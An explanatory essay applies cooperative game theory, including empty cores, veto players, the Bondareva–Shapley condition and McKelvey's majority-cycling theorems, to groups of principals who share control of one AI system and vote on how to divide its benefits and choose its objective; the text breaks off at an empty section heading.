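# Empty Cores and Majority Capture of a Shared AI

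## What is a majority game, and when is its core empty?

A majority game is a mathematical model of a group that decides by voting. Any coalition with enough votes can decide for the whole group, and a coalition without enough votes can decide nothing. Economists and political scientists use such games to study parliaments, shareholders and committees. The model also fits several parties sharing control of one AI system. For example, a few states might jointly fund one very capable model under a charter that lets a majority of them decide who uses it and for what. Each party with a share of control is a *principal*, and the system they control together is a *shared AI*.

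Under such a charter, a bare majority of the principals can vote to take the whole AI for itself, and a different majority can then vote to take it back. In cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve through binding agreements, the *core* is the set of outcomes that no coalition would want to overturn in this way. In many majority games the core is empty, so for every possible outcome, some coalition has both the votes and the motive to replace it.

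### Three principals and one AI

Suppose three principals, A, B and C, share an AI that yields one unit of benefit. The benefit could be anything they can split in any proportion, such as a year of computing time or the income from selling the AI's services. Any two of them can take control of the AI and divide the unit as they like, but one alone cannot.

The three principals begin with an equal split, a third each. A and B notice that they do not need C, so they take control and keep half each. Both gain a sixth, and C drops to zero. Any share above zero is now an improvement for C, so C offers B three quarters and keeps one quarter, and B accepts. A, now left with nothing, proposes to C that they return to the equal split. C would move up from a quarter to a third and A from zero to a third, so both agree, and the three are back where they started.

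| Division in force | A | B | C | Pair that prefers the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A and B |
| A and B exclude C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | B and C |
| C wins B over | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | A and C |
| Equal split again | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A and B |

Nobody made a mistake along the way, since at every step both members of the pair that acted immediately gained. The particular numbers don't matter much. In any division, at least one principal holds something, so the other two together hold less than the whole unit. Those two can take the whole unit and split it so that both gain.

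### Coalitions, quotas and votes

A *coalition* is any group of one or more principals. Three principals can form seven: A, B and C alone, the three pairs, and all three together. An *allocation* divides the whole benefit among the principals, in shares that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each row of the table is an allocation. The *worth* of a coalition S, written v(S), is the amount S can secure for its members without anybody else's help. In the example, every pair is worth 1, all three together are worth 1, and each principal alone is worth 0.

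In a *simple game*, every coalition is worth either 1 or 0. Lloyd Shapley's *Simple Games* (1954) defined it as a game in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". A coalition worth 1 is a *winning coalition*, and one worth 0 is a losing coalition. A *minimal winning coalition* is one that would lose if any single member left. In the example, each pair of principals is a minimal winning coalition. All three principals together also win, but that coalition is not minimal because it would still win if any one of them left. Any two principals therefore gain nothing by giving the third a share, and this makes agreement among all three unstable.

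The *quota* is the number or share of votes that a coalition needs to win. In the example, the quota is two votes out of three, written "2 of 3". Rule-makers normally set the quota above half of all votes, because otherwise two separate coalitions could both win.

Principals may also hold different numbers of votes. In *The Core*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, four parties in a parliament hold 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats, and a $100 million spending bill needs 51 votes to pass. The minimal winning coalitions are the largest party with any one of the others, and the three smaller parties together. A consortium that divided votes over an AI in these proportions would have the same minimal winning coalitions.

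A member's vote count can be a poor guide to its influence. Modica, in *Class notes on Cooperative Games*, gives the case of four people who hold 10, 30, 30 and 40 votes under simple majority rule. Any two of the three larger holders can win, and the holder of 10 votes never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. This is the same game as that of A, B and C, with a fourth member who has votes but no influence. If one of the 30-vote holders had only 20, the 10 votes would matter, because the three smaller holders could then outvote the largest only by all voting together.

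Conversely, very different charters can amount to the same game, because only the list of winning coalitions matters in a simple game. In Airiau's *Cooperative Games Lecture 8*, four players have one vote each and player 1 decides ties. Player 1 wins with any one partner, and the other three win together, as in the parliament with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats.

A *veto player* is a principal who belongs to every winning coalition, so nothing passes without it. The 2-of-3 game has none, since each principal is missing from one winning pair. The parliament has none either, because the other three parties combined can outvote even the party with 45 seats. But if the quota rises to 80, as Jackson and colleagues suppose next, a winning coalition needs the 45-seat party, the 25-seat party and at least one of the small parties, so the two larger parties are both veto players.

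A *blocking coalition* is a group that cannot decide alone but can stop everyone else from deciding. With the quota at 80, the two 15-seat parties together form one, because the other two parties have only 70 votes. The 2-of-3 game has no blocking coalition, because one principal cannot stop the other two, and any two can decide by themselves.

### Testing for the core

The core is the set of allocations that no coalition can replace with one that all its members prefer. A coalition can do this only when its members together receive less than its worth, in which case it can take its full worth and share out the difference so that every member gains. So an allocation is in the core exactly when every coalition receives at least its worth.

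Jackson and colleagues compare the core to a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing course alone. For an allocation to be in the core, no group can gain by deviating together either. When three principals share an AI under a 2-of-3 rule, none of them can improve on any allocation by acting alone, so every allocation would pass a test limited to individual deviations. The game is unstable because some pair can always do better by acting together.

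To prove that the core of this game is empty, let a, b and c be the shares of the three principals.

1. Each pair is worth 1, so a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.
2. Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3.
3. The shares total 1, so 2 ≥ 3, which is false.

The parliament with a quota of 51 also has an empty core, but for a different reason. The three smaller parties can pass the bill without the largest one, so a core allocation must give them the entire $100 million. That leaves the largest party with nothing, so it can make a better offer to whichever of the three received least.

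Choosing a fair division does not make it stable. The Shapley value, a well-known standard of fair division, gives each player the average amount it adds on joining a group, taken over every order in which the players could join. For the parliament, Jackson and colleagues put the Shapley value at $50 million for the largest party and about $16.7 million for each of the others. Yet the two largest parties can pass the bill between themselves and take, say, $75 million and $25 million, so both do better. The equal split among A, B and C, which was the first division to be overturned, is also the Shapley value of its game.

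With a quota of 80 the core is no longer empty. Any division of the whole $100 million between the two veto players belongs to it, and the two 15-seat parties get nothing, although one of them has to vote yes. Neither can hold out for a share on its own, since the other can take its place. (A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto player, a theorem that the next section proves.)

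The argument so far assumes that a pair gets the full benefit after pushing out the third principal, which may not be true. Modica considers a version where three players together produce 1, any two produce only an amount α between 0 and 1, and a single player produces nothing. The three-line proof then ends with 2 ≥ 3α instead of 2 ≥ 3, so the core is nonempty when α is at most two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the equal split is the only allocation in the core. Below that, the core also includes unequal splits, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 when a pair can produce 0.6.

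So the equal split among three principals is secure exactly when a takeover would destroy at least a third of the AI's value. The loss depends on what the third principal supplies. Chips or electricity that nobody else can provide would count toward it, but money already spent on training would not, since the trained system keeps working without that principal.

### Dividing a benefit or choosing an objective

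There are two ways to model a shared AI. In the *division game*, the principals split a fixed benefit, as A, B and C did, so one principal's gain is another's loss. A coalition can shut out everyone else completely.

In the *objective-choice game*, the principals choose one objective for an AI that they all share. Suppose that three principals must settle how readily the AI refuses dangerous requests. It cannot be strict for one principal and lax for another. Theorists picture the possible objectives as points in a space, with one dimension for each matter on which the principals may differ. Strictness could be one dimension, and the weight that the AI gives to each country's interests another. The principals vote between points, and the AI keeps its current objective, the *status quo*, until a winning coalition agrees to change it.

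A coalition has no numerical worth in the objective-choice game, so the core is defined by preferences. An objective is in the core if no winning coalition unanimously prefers another objective to it. The quota, winning coalitions and veto players work as they do in the division game, but whether the core is empty can also depend on what the principals want. In the division game each principal wants more, whereas principals choosing an objective may largely agree, and if they want nearly the same AI, they have little reason to form a new majority.

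Real disputes over a shared AI would probably involve both choosing its objective and dividing its benefit, because a coalition that controls the objective can divide the benefit in its own favor by choosing work that helps its members.

### What the core assumes

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core as the natural prediction when players can "freely get together in groups". This requires that any two principals can find each other, talk and strike a deal without delay, and that no rule forbids side agreements. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure that the economists Motty Perry and Philip Reny designed in 1994 to capture this freedom. Anyone may speak at any moment, the first speaker names a coalition and a payoff for its members, and the coalition leaves with that payoff if all its members accept. The stationary equilibria of this procedure match the core, but only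 for games whose core is not empty. The procedure therefore supports the core as a prediction when coalitions form freely, but it doesn't predict how A, B and C would behave, because the core of their game is empty.

The core also assumes that coalitions can enforce their agreements. When A and B push C out and promise each other half, each must be able to rely on the other's promise. A court, a treaty or a technical control on the AI could enforce these promises. Without one, A may suspect that B will take the whole unit as soon as C is gone, and may prefer to keep C around. Serrano notes that the players left out must also be unable to stop a coalition from reaching its payoffs. If C could cut the power to the data centre in revenge, a takeover by A and B would be worth less than 1, and the calculation with α would apply.

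Finally, any coalition in control must remain replaceable. C could bid B away because B and C still had the votes to take the AI back. If A and B had used their first day in charge to rewrite the voting rule or change who holds the access keys, no offer from C would have helped, and the first coalition to capture the AI would have kept it permanently.

Under these assumptions, an empty core means that for every outcome, some coalition could replace it and would like to. Serrano calls this a situation of "strong instability". Modica goes further, saying that an empty core "predicts chaos", which is too strong. The definition of the core includes no clock, order of moves or cost of reopening a deal, so it can't be used to predict how often the principals will change partners. A and B might settle on half each and stay there for years because each fears being left out of the next deal. All three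 might keep the equal split out of habit. They might also keep cycling through deals. The model includes only offers and votes, not violence. Other theories, including the much older idea of stable sets, try to predict which outcomes to expect when the core is empty.

There is some evidence that people can reach agreement anyway. *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014) reports an experiment with a bargaining game about a jazz band. Three musicians know what each could earn alone and what each duo could earn, and they must divide what the trio can earn. Even when the core was empty, the most likely results were agreements among all three. The experiment used only one game, and its payoffs differ from those of a pure majority game. But it shows that players sometimes stop bargaining while a better offer is still available to two of them.

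### Where the idea came from

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth introduced the idea of the core in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He studied people who trade with one another and can revise their bargains, and he looked for the bargains that no group of traders could improve on. Serrano reports that Edgeworth called these "final settlements".

Game theory took shape in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book's table of contents, reproduced by the Mathematical Association of America, lists a section on "the simple majority game of three persons", whose analysis begins with the "necessity of 'understandings'" between players. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their general theory on stable sets, and von Neumann conjectured that every game has one.

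According to Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing “Edgeworth Market Games”*, the core came out of attempts by two mathematics graduate students at Princeton, Shapley and Donald Gillies, to prove or disprove that conjecture. Gillies discussed the core in his 1953 dissertation, and Shapley lectured on it as a solution in its own right that autumn. Their friend Martin Shubik, the only one of them expected to know economics, pointed out that Edgeworth had already had the idea.

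Sources still disagree mildly about who deserves credit for the core. Serrano credits Gillies, for a 1959 paper. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, argues that Shapley was the first to define the core as a solution, in 1955. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* credits both men, as is common practice.

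## Why does dividing an AI's benefits need a veto player?

In the parliament with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats, a quota of 51 left no stable way to divide the money. A quota of 80 left many, because it made two of the parties veto players, meaning that every winning coalition needed both. In general, a simple game has a nonempty core exactly when at least one principal is a veto player. Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009), in *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, call this a "folklore result", one that specialists have long known but credit to nobody in particular.

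### The proof

Suppose first that A is a veto player and receives the whole benefit. Every winning coalition contains A, so it already receives 1, the most it could take. A losing coalition can't secure anything. No coalition can improve on this division, so the core contains at least one allocation.

If nobody has a veto, some coalition can improve on any division, so the core is empty. The shares in any division add up to 1, so somebody, say B, holds more than zero. Since B has no veto, some coalition wins without B, and it still wins if everyone except B joins it. Together, these others hold 1 minus B's share. They can exclude B, take the full 1 and split B's share among themselves, so that each of them gains.

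Endriss (2010), in *Further Topics in Voting*, gives the proof in much this form and derives from it a test for whether a charter allows any stable division. The test checks, for each principal, whether all the others could win without that one. Nine principals can form 511 coalitions, but the test takes only nine checks.

### Who gets the benefit

The second half of the proof also shows which divisions are in the core. If a principal without a veto holds anything, the others can take it, so a core division gives every such principal zero. Conversely, any division of the whole benefit among the veto players is in the core, because each winning coalition includes all of them and so already receives 1. *A Special Class of TU games*, a set of lecture notes on voting games, proves both statements.

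Suppose three principals share an AI under a charter that lets any two of them decide, as long as A is one of the two. A is the only veto player, and the only division in the core gives A everything. If A offers B a third, C would get nothing, so C will join A for a quarter. B will then settle for a fifth, and the underbidding ends only at zero. B and C can't make A underbid in the same way, because neither can win without A. They could promise each other to vote only as a pair, and A can't win alone. But if the pact earned them a quarter each, A could offer C three eighths to break it and keep five eighths instead of half.

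If the charter requires both A and B, every split between A and B is in the core, including 50–50 and 99–1. The core doesn't determine which split they will choose. Under unanimity, all three are veto players, and every possible division is in the core.

A division that is stable in this sense can be very unfair. With one veto player, the only stable division gives that player everything. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with vetoes, and its resolutions need nine votes out of fifteen. If the Council's rule governed the division of an AI's benefits, every stable division would split everything among the permanent members and leave the ten elected members with nothing, although no resolution could pass without at least four of them.

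### Weighted votes

When principals hold different numbers of votes, a principal has a veto exactly when all the others together have too few votes to meet the quota. The example from Jackson and colleagues, with 100 seats and $100 million to divide, then has the following results for each possible majority quota.

| Quota | Veto players | Stable divisions of the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 51 to 55 | None | None |
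| 56 to 75 | The 45-seat party | The 45-seat party takes all of it |
| 76 to 85 | The 45-seat and 25-seat parties | Any split between these two |
| 86 to 100 | All four | Any division |

Raising the quota from 55 to 56 ends the instability by giving everything to the largest party, because the other three parties have only 55 seats together and can no longer win without it. The 15-seat parties become secure only at a quota of 86. A small principal in an AI consortium that votes for a higher quota to make the division stable may therefore lose its share of the benefits.

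*A Special Class of TU games* includes a game in which four players hold 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes and a coalition needs 7 to win. The three smaller holders have only six votes together, so the largest is a veto player and the core gives it the whole benefit. The Shapley value, the standard of fair division from the last section, gives the four players 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12.

The same notes describe what happens when a voter splits in two. Suppose three principals have two votes each and the quota is five, so each has a veto. One of them then splits into two bodies with one vote each. The other two principals now need only one of these bodies and can play them off against each other. Both halves get nothing in the core, although together they could still block every decision, because a veto protects its holder's share only if a single principal can exercise it alone.

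### Why a supermajority is not enough

Many charters try to prevent narrow takeovers by requiring two thirds or three quarters of the votes. In a division game with equal votes, this doesn't produce a core unless the quota requires every vote. Under any lower quota, a proposal can pass without any one principal, so nobody has a veto.

An averaging argument shows how far each voting rule falls short of a stable division. Suppose nine principals sit around a table, the benefit totals 1, and any five principals can take all of it. Each principal and the next four clockwise form a winning coalition, which gives nine coalitions, with each principal in exactly five. The nine coalitions' shares therefore add up to 5, and the average coalition receives 5/9. So under any division, some winning coalition receives at most 5/9 of the benefit and has a reason to revolt, because it could take all of it.

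With a quota of eight, the same seating gives winning coalitions an average of 8/9, which is still below the 1 each needs. With a quota of nine, the only winning coalition is the whole group, which always receives exactly 1. In general, a quota of q among n players gives an average of q/n, so only unanimity allows a stable division.

Bachrach and colleagues use this rotation to calculate the *cost of stability*. This is the smallest payment from an outside sponsor, made only if everyone stays together, that would make the core nonempty. With n principals and equal votes, it equals (n/q − 1) times the benefit.

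| Votes needed, out of 9 | Average share of a smallest winning coalition | Gain per member from overturning an equal split | Outside payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9 | From 1/9 to 1/5 | 4/5 of the benefit |
| 8 | 8/9 | From 1/9 to 1/8 | 1/8 of the benefit |
| 9 | 1 | None | Nothing |

A high quota does reduce the temptation. Members of a five-vote majority can raise their shares by 80 percent, and members of an eight-vote majority by only 12.5 percent. But a takeover that costs nothing is worth doing for any gain. Redistributing the votes can't close the gap either, since Bachrach and colleagues prove that a weighted voting game without a veto player always needs an outside payment of at least 1/n of the benefit. (These results concern the division of a benefit; a supermajority can stabilize the choice of an objective, as a later section explains.)

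### The Bondareva–Shapley condition

The seating argument relies on equal votes, but its general form covers any game that assigns each coalition a numerical worth, including games where some coalitions are worth more than others. Olga Bondareva proved the general form in 1963, and Shapley published it in English in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London explain the condition as a problem of allocating time. Each principal has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it belongs to. All members of a coalition must spend the same fraction of their time on it, and the coalition earns that fraction of its worth. The core is nonempty exactly when no schedule earns more in total than the coalition of all the principals is worth.

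Suppose three principals share an AI under a 2-of-3 rule and each pair operates it half the time. Each principal then spends half its time with each partner. The three pairs earn a half each, or 1.5 in total, which is more than the 1 that all three can divide. With nine principals in a circle and a quota of five, the nine coalitions of five neighbors can each operate a fifth of the time, earning 9/5 in total. With a quota of eight, the nine coalitions that leave out one principal can each operate an eighth of the time, earning 9/8 in total. The excess over 1 is 4/5 for a quota of five and 1/8 for a quota of eight, the same as the outside payments in the table.

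Half of the theorem is easy to prove. In a core division, every coalition receives at least its worth. If we multiply what each coalition receives by the fraction of time it operates and add up the results, the sum is at least what the schedule earns. Each principal's fractions add up to 1, so the sum counts every share exactly once and equals the joint worth. No schedule can therefore earn more than the joint worth. The converse uses linear programming, the mathematics of optimizing under linear constraints. The smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the earnings of the best schedule, so if no schedule earns more than the joint worth, the joint worth is enough to satisfy everyone.

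The veto theorem follows as a special case. If A belongs to every winning coalition, these coalitions all share A's one unit of time, so no schedule can earn more than 1. If nobody has a veto, every coalition that leaves out a single principal wins, and running each of these n coalitions for 1/(n − 1) of a unit of time earns n/(n − 1), which is more than 1.

The general condition matters when some coalitions are worth something, but less than the whole group. Wolansky (2015), in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games*, gives an example in which all three players together are worth 1, each pair 3/4 and each player alone nothing. Splitting the group loses value, since a pair and a lone player earn only 3/4 between them. Yet the core is empty, because the three pairs would earn 9/8 in total if each worked together half the time. For three players who lose by splitting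 up, the core is nonempty exactly when the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than twice the joint worth.

Principals who contribute unequally can still pass this test. Suppose A owns most of the chips, so A and B together could get 0.9 of an AI's joint value, A and C 0.8, and B and C only 0.2. These values sum to 1.9, which is less than 2, so stable divisions exist, such as 0.75 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C. An equal split is not stable, because A and B would get only two thirds between them when they could get 0.9 without C.

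Checking larger groups in this way soon becomes laborious. Zinchenko's *A Simple Way to Obtain the Sufficient Nonemptiness Conditions* gives the number of inequalities in the condition as 5 for three players, 41 for four, 1,291 for five and more than 132 million for seven. In a simple game with seven players, seven checks for a veto player replace all of these inequalities.

### When a takeover destroys value

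In the last section, a pair that expelled the third principal could lose part of the AI's value. The same idea extends to any quota q. Suppose that any coalition of at least q of the n principals, but not all of them, obtains only a share a of what the AI yields when everyone runs it together. If each principal receives 1/n, the smallest winning coalition holds q/n and larger ones hold more, so no coalition can gain by a takeover when a is at most q/n. If a is above q/n, the averaging argument shows that under every division some coalition of q principals holds less than a. So the core is nonempty exactly when a ≤ q/n. For three principals under a 2-of-3 rule, this gives the two thirds found earlier.

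| Votes needed, out of 9 | Largest a with a stable division | Loss a takeover must cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9 | At least 4/9 |
| 6 | 2/3 | At least 1/3 |
| 7 | 7/9 | At least 2/9 |
| 8 | 8/9 | At least 1/9 |
| 9 | 1 | None |

Supermajorities are useful under these conditions. If a takeover would destroy a fifth of the AI's value, a is 0.8, and a quota of eight out of nine is enough but seven is not. If it would destroy only a tenth, the quota has to be nine.

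The table treats a takeover by five principals and one by eight as equally destructive, but eight who expel one will usually lose less than five who expel four. When the principals are interchangeable, the division is stable only if no coalition of s members, from the quota up to eight, can obtain more than s/9 of the total benefits. A higher quota removes this condition for small coalitions, but the condition for eight remains until the rule is unanimity. So if expelling any one principal would lose less than a ninth of the benefits, no quota short of nine makes the division stable.

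No principal, whatever its size, can receive more in the core than the loss its departure would cause, because the others must receive at least what they could obtain by themselves. In a simple game, a principal without a veto gets nothing because its departure causes no loss. The shares add up to the AI's whole value, so the core can be nonempty only if the losses from removing each principal in turn add up to at least that much. In the example with A's chips, the losses are 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C, for a total of 1.1.

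Costly capture works, in a sense, by giving each principal part of a veto. Derks (1987), in *Decomposition of Games with Non-empty Core into Veto-Controlled Simple Games*, describes how to break down any game with nonnegative worths and a nonempty core into a weighted sum of simple games that each have a veto player. If there are three principals and any pair can obtain exactly two thirds of the AI's value, that value behaves like three equal parts, each with a different principal as its veto player. A pair can obtain a part only if it includes that part's veto player, so it gets two parts and loses the third.

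### What an AI would lose in a takeover

How large a would be for a real shared AI is an empirical question, and the theory gives no estimate. Besides chips and electricity, the coalition could lose the excluded principal's engineers in a takeover, or a flow of fresh data, such as new medical records. It could also lose its legitimacy if customers, courts or foreign governments refused to deal with an AI they regarded as stolen.

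Some of these losses take time to appear. Losing engineers would do little harm to a finished system in the first week, but it might delay the system's successor by a year. So *a* could be close to 1 for a coalition that wants the AI for one urgent purpose, but it is lower for one that plans to use and improve the AI for a decade.

An AI's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it behaves, are a file that a coalition can copy. A principal that supplied training data can't take it back afterward, just as it can't recover money it spent on training. A coalition that has a copy of the weights and enough chips of its own to run the AI may therefore lose very little by expelling the other principals.

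The equal split may fail even when a coalition loses the chips of the principals it excludes. Suppose nine principals each supply a ninth of the computing power. If the AI's value rises in proportion to computing power, five principals keep 5/9 of the value, and the equal split just survives. If the value instead rises with the square root of computing power, five principals keep about 75 percent of it and eight keep about 94 percent. Both figures exceed the limits in the table, so the core is empty at every quota below nine. The faster returns to scale diminish, the less a principal's chips protect it from exclusion.

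Unanimity can also fail when principals hold copies of the weights. Suppose three principals each have a copy and could each obtain half of the joint value by running the AI alone. Each would demand at least half to stay, so their demands would total at least one and a half times the joint value. Requiring everyone's consent for joint decisions doesn't help, because a principal can leave and use its own copy. A veto keeps a division stable only if it covers every use of the AI, including uses outside the consortium.

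Principals could try to lower a by arranging that the AI can't run well unless each of them supplies something it controls. They might keep part of the necessary hardware in each member's territory, or keep the staff on separate payrolls. Each member could then protect a share roughly as large as the damage it could do by leaving, but it could also use that power to hold out for better terms.

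## Why can a majority keep overturning an AI's objective?

Unlike a division of benefits, an AI's objective can be stable without a veto player. But under simple majority rule, this normally happens only when the principals disagree about a single issue.

### One disagreement and the median principal

Suppose five principals, with one vote each, disagree only about how cautious the AI should be. The scale runs from 0, where the AI refuses almost nothing, to 100, where it refuses anything with the slightest risk. The principals' ideal settings are 10, 30, 45, 70 and 90, and each prefers settings closer to its own. If the AI is at 70, somebody can propose 45, and the principals at 10, 30 and 45 will vote for it. No proposal can then beat 45, because those three oppose raising the setting and the principals at 45, 70 and 90 oppose lowering it. The median position, 45, is therefore the only setting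 in the core.

The economist Duncan Black proved this *median voter theorem* in 1948. Miller's (2014) version, in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, requires an odd number of voters, simple majority rule and *single-peaked* preferences. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if it prefers the nearer of any two settings on the same side of its ideal. With an even number of voters, every setting between the two middle positions is in the core.

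The principal at 45 has no veto, since the other four have enough votes to overrule it. But two of them want more caution and two want less, so they never agree on a change. The principals at the extremes also have little influence. If the principal at 90 wanted 100 instead, the outcome would still be 45.

### Two disagreements and the triangle

Now suppose the principals also disagree about how much weight the AI should give to people outside the consortium. Each objective is then a point (x, y), where x is the level of caution and y is the weight for outsiders. There are three principals, and two votes decide. A wants little caution and little weight for outsiders, so its ideal point is (0, 0). B wants a cautious AI that serves only members, at (6, 0), and C wants a permissive AI that cares about outsiders, at (0, 6). Each principal prefers whichever objective is closer in straight-line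 distance to its ideal point, an assumption called Euclidean preferences.

Every objective then loses to another by two votes to one:

1. If y is not 0, A and B both prefer (x, 0). Their ideal points lie on the line y = 0, so moving straight to that line brings the AI closer to both.
2. If x is not 0, A and C both prefer (0, y), for the same reason.
3. If x + y is not 6, B and C both prefer the nearest point on the line x + y = 6, which runs through their ideal points.

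An objective could survive all three proposals only if x and y were both 0 and also added up to 6. That is impossible, so the core is empty. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, credit the economist Joseph Greenberg with a general version of this argument for any number of dimensions.

The votes can even lead to an objective that all three principals like less than the one they started with:

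| Objective in force | Distance from A's ideal | From B's ideal | From C's ideal | Who votes for the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | A and B |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | A and C |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | B and C |
| (5, 5) | 7.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | All three, to return to (2, 2) |

In each vote, everyone who supported the change got an AI closer to what they wanted, but after three votes all three principals were worse off than at the start.

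### Plott's symmetry condition

A *median line* is a line with at most half of the voters' ideal points on either side. With Euclidean preferences and an odd number of voters, an objective in two dimensions is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. In the triangle, all three sides are median lines, and no point lies on all three.

The economist Charles Plott worked out the conditions for such a common point to exist in 1967. One voter's ideal point must lie at the center, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Suppose five principals have ideal points at (3, 3), (0, 3), (6, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 6). Any move away from (3, 3) takes the AI farther from the principal in the middle and from at least one member of each pair. At least three of the five therefore oppose it, so (3, 3) is in the core.

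If the middle principal's ideal shifts slightly, to (3.2, 3.1), the core disappears. The old center now loses to (3.1, 3.05), which the middle principal and those at (6, 3) and (3, 6) prefer. The middle principal's new ideal loses to (3.2, 3), which is closer to the principals at (0, 3), (6, 3) and (3, 0). Real opinions will almost never line up exactly, so Plott's condition almost never holds. *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025) quotes Gerald Kramer's 1973 judgment that such conditions are probably about as restrictive as requiring complete unanimity.

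Unequal votes can make an objective stable in a less fragile way. The parliament with 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats and a quota of 51 had no stable way to divide its money. Suppose it instead chooses an objective for the AI, and the largest party's ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three parties' ideal points. The largest party opposes any move away from its ideal, so a change needs the votes of all three others. But no move from a point inside a triangle gets closer to all three corners. The largest party's ideal is therefore in the core, and it stays there if the parties' positions shift a little.

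Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017) found in *The uncovered set and its applications* that after Israel's 1992 election, the estimated position of the Labor Party, which was large and fairly central, could beat every alternative in the Knesset. An AI consortium with one large, moderate member could be stable for the same reason, though only at that member's preferred objective.

### McKelvey's theorems

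Without such a center, a majority can overturn any objective. Richard McKelvey, an American political scientist, proved something stronger in two papers.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) studies voters with Euclidean preferences in two or more dimensions. He shows that if every objective loses to some other by majority vote, then for any two objectives x and y, a finite sequence leads from x to y in which a majority prefers each objective to the one before.

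The second, McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), covers a much wider range of preferences. It requires only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters have locally identical preferences. A majority path then connects "almost any two points", and exceptions require extremely restrictive conditions. The result also holds for any *strong simple game*, a voting rule under which, whenever a coalition can't win, everyone outside it can. The 2-of-3 rule is strong, but rules that allow blocking coalitions are not, so the theorem doesn't cover supermajority rules, some of which restore stability.

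Miller explains the paths with the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. For three voters it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, so for A, B and C its center is at about (1.76, 1.76) and its radius r is about 1.76. Any objective beats every other that is more than 2r farther from the center of the yolk. When the core is empty, every objective also loses to at least one that is farther out. A series of votes can therefore move the AI outward from x until its objective is more than 2r farther from the center than y is. A majority then prefers y, so one more vote moves the AI there.

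The table follows this pattern. Three votes move the AI from 0.3 to 4.6 units from the center. That difference of 4.3 is more than 2r, which is about 3.5, so (2, 2) is then certain to win.

### The power to set the agenda

McKelvey concluded from the 1976 theorem that a person who decides what a group votes on can obtain almost any result, provided that person knows all the members' preferences and can count on them to vote for the option they prefer each time.

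Suppose A sets the agenda and the AI starts at (2, 2). A proposes (2, 0), which B supports, then (0, 0), which C supports, and then ends the voting. A has its ideal AI after two fair votes. B and C each voted for one change that brought the AI closer to their own ideal, but the AI ended up at a distance of 6 from each of their ideals, compared with 4.5 at the start.

A's plan fails if B and C look ahead and know that (0, 0) will come up second. If they reject (2, 0) in the first vote, the second vote is between (2, 2) and (0, 0), and both prefer (2, 2). B should therefore vote against (2, 0) even though it prefers (2, 0) to (2, 2). A secretariat that controls the agenda for a shared AI has more power when the members don't know which proposals are coming.

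The size of the yolk also limits how far an agenda-setter can move the outcome. *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* (Grofman and Feld, 1992) gives an example with nine voters spaced evenly around a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the yolk's radius is about 0.17. No single vote can take the outcome more than about 0.35 farther from the center, so it takes at least three votes to get from the center to the circle. Feld, Grofman and Miller concluded that agendas move outcomes toward the center much more easily than away from it.

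The yolk tends to shrink as groups grow. In simulations Miller describes, its expected radius with several hundred randomly placed voters was about a quarter of that for most small groups. It can be much larger when voters are clustered. In Miller's example of 435 voters in blocs of 218 and 217, the yolk lies against the inner edge of the larger bloc, and one voter switching blocs would move it across to the other. A consortium with a few members in two camps could therefore have a large yolk, and a single defection could shift the likely objective a long way.

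A charter can restrict the agenda by requiring a separate vote on each issue. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle called the stable outcomes that such rules create *structure-induced equilibria*. In the triangle, the principals' median preferred caution and median preferred weight for outsiders are both 0. Separate votes therefore settle on (0, 0), which is what A wants, although B and C would both prefer (3, 3). If the charter instead required one vote on the sum of the two scores and another on the difference between them, the medians would be 6 and 0, and the result would be (3, 3). Whoever defines the issues can thus decide the outcome.

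### What the theorems leave open

McKelvey's theorems establish that a path of majority votes exists. They don't imply that voters will follow it because, like the definition of the core, they don't include the order of moves or how hard it is to reopen a decision. William Riker nevertheless concluded in 1980 that politics had no equilibria to predict, and that without them "we cannot know much about the future at all". Fiorina and Shepsle, in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, replied that a science of politics doesn't depend on equilibrium in this sense.

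Voting may settle down because people don't bother with small gains. Crès and Tvede study voters who support a change only if it is clearly better for them. For three voters in a triangle whose angles are all below 120 degrees, their result implies that a stable objective exists if each voter supports only changes that cut its distance from the AI's objective by more than 13.4 percent. For A, B and C, this objective is at about (1.27, 1.27). A and B would both gain if the weight for outsiders fell from there to 0, but B's distance would fall by only about 3.5 percent, so B wouldn't vote for it. With a threshold of 30 percent, a stable objective exists for any number of voters and dimensions. However, principals may not be so indifferent to small improvements in a very powerful AI.

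### The uncovered set

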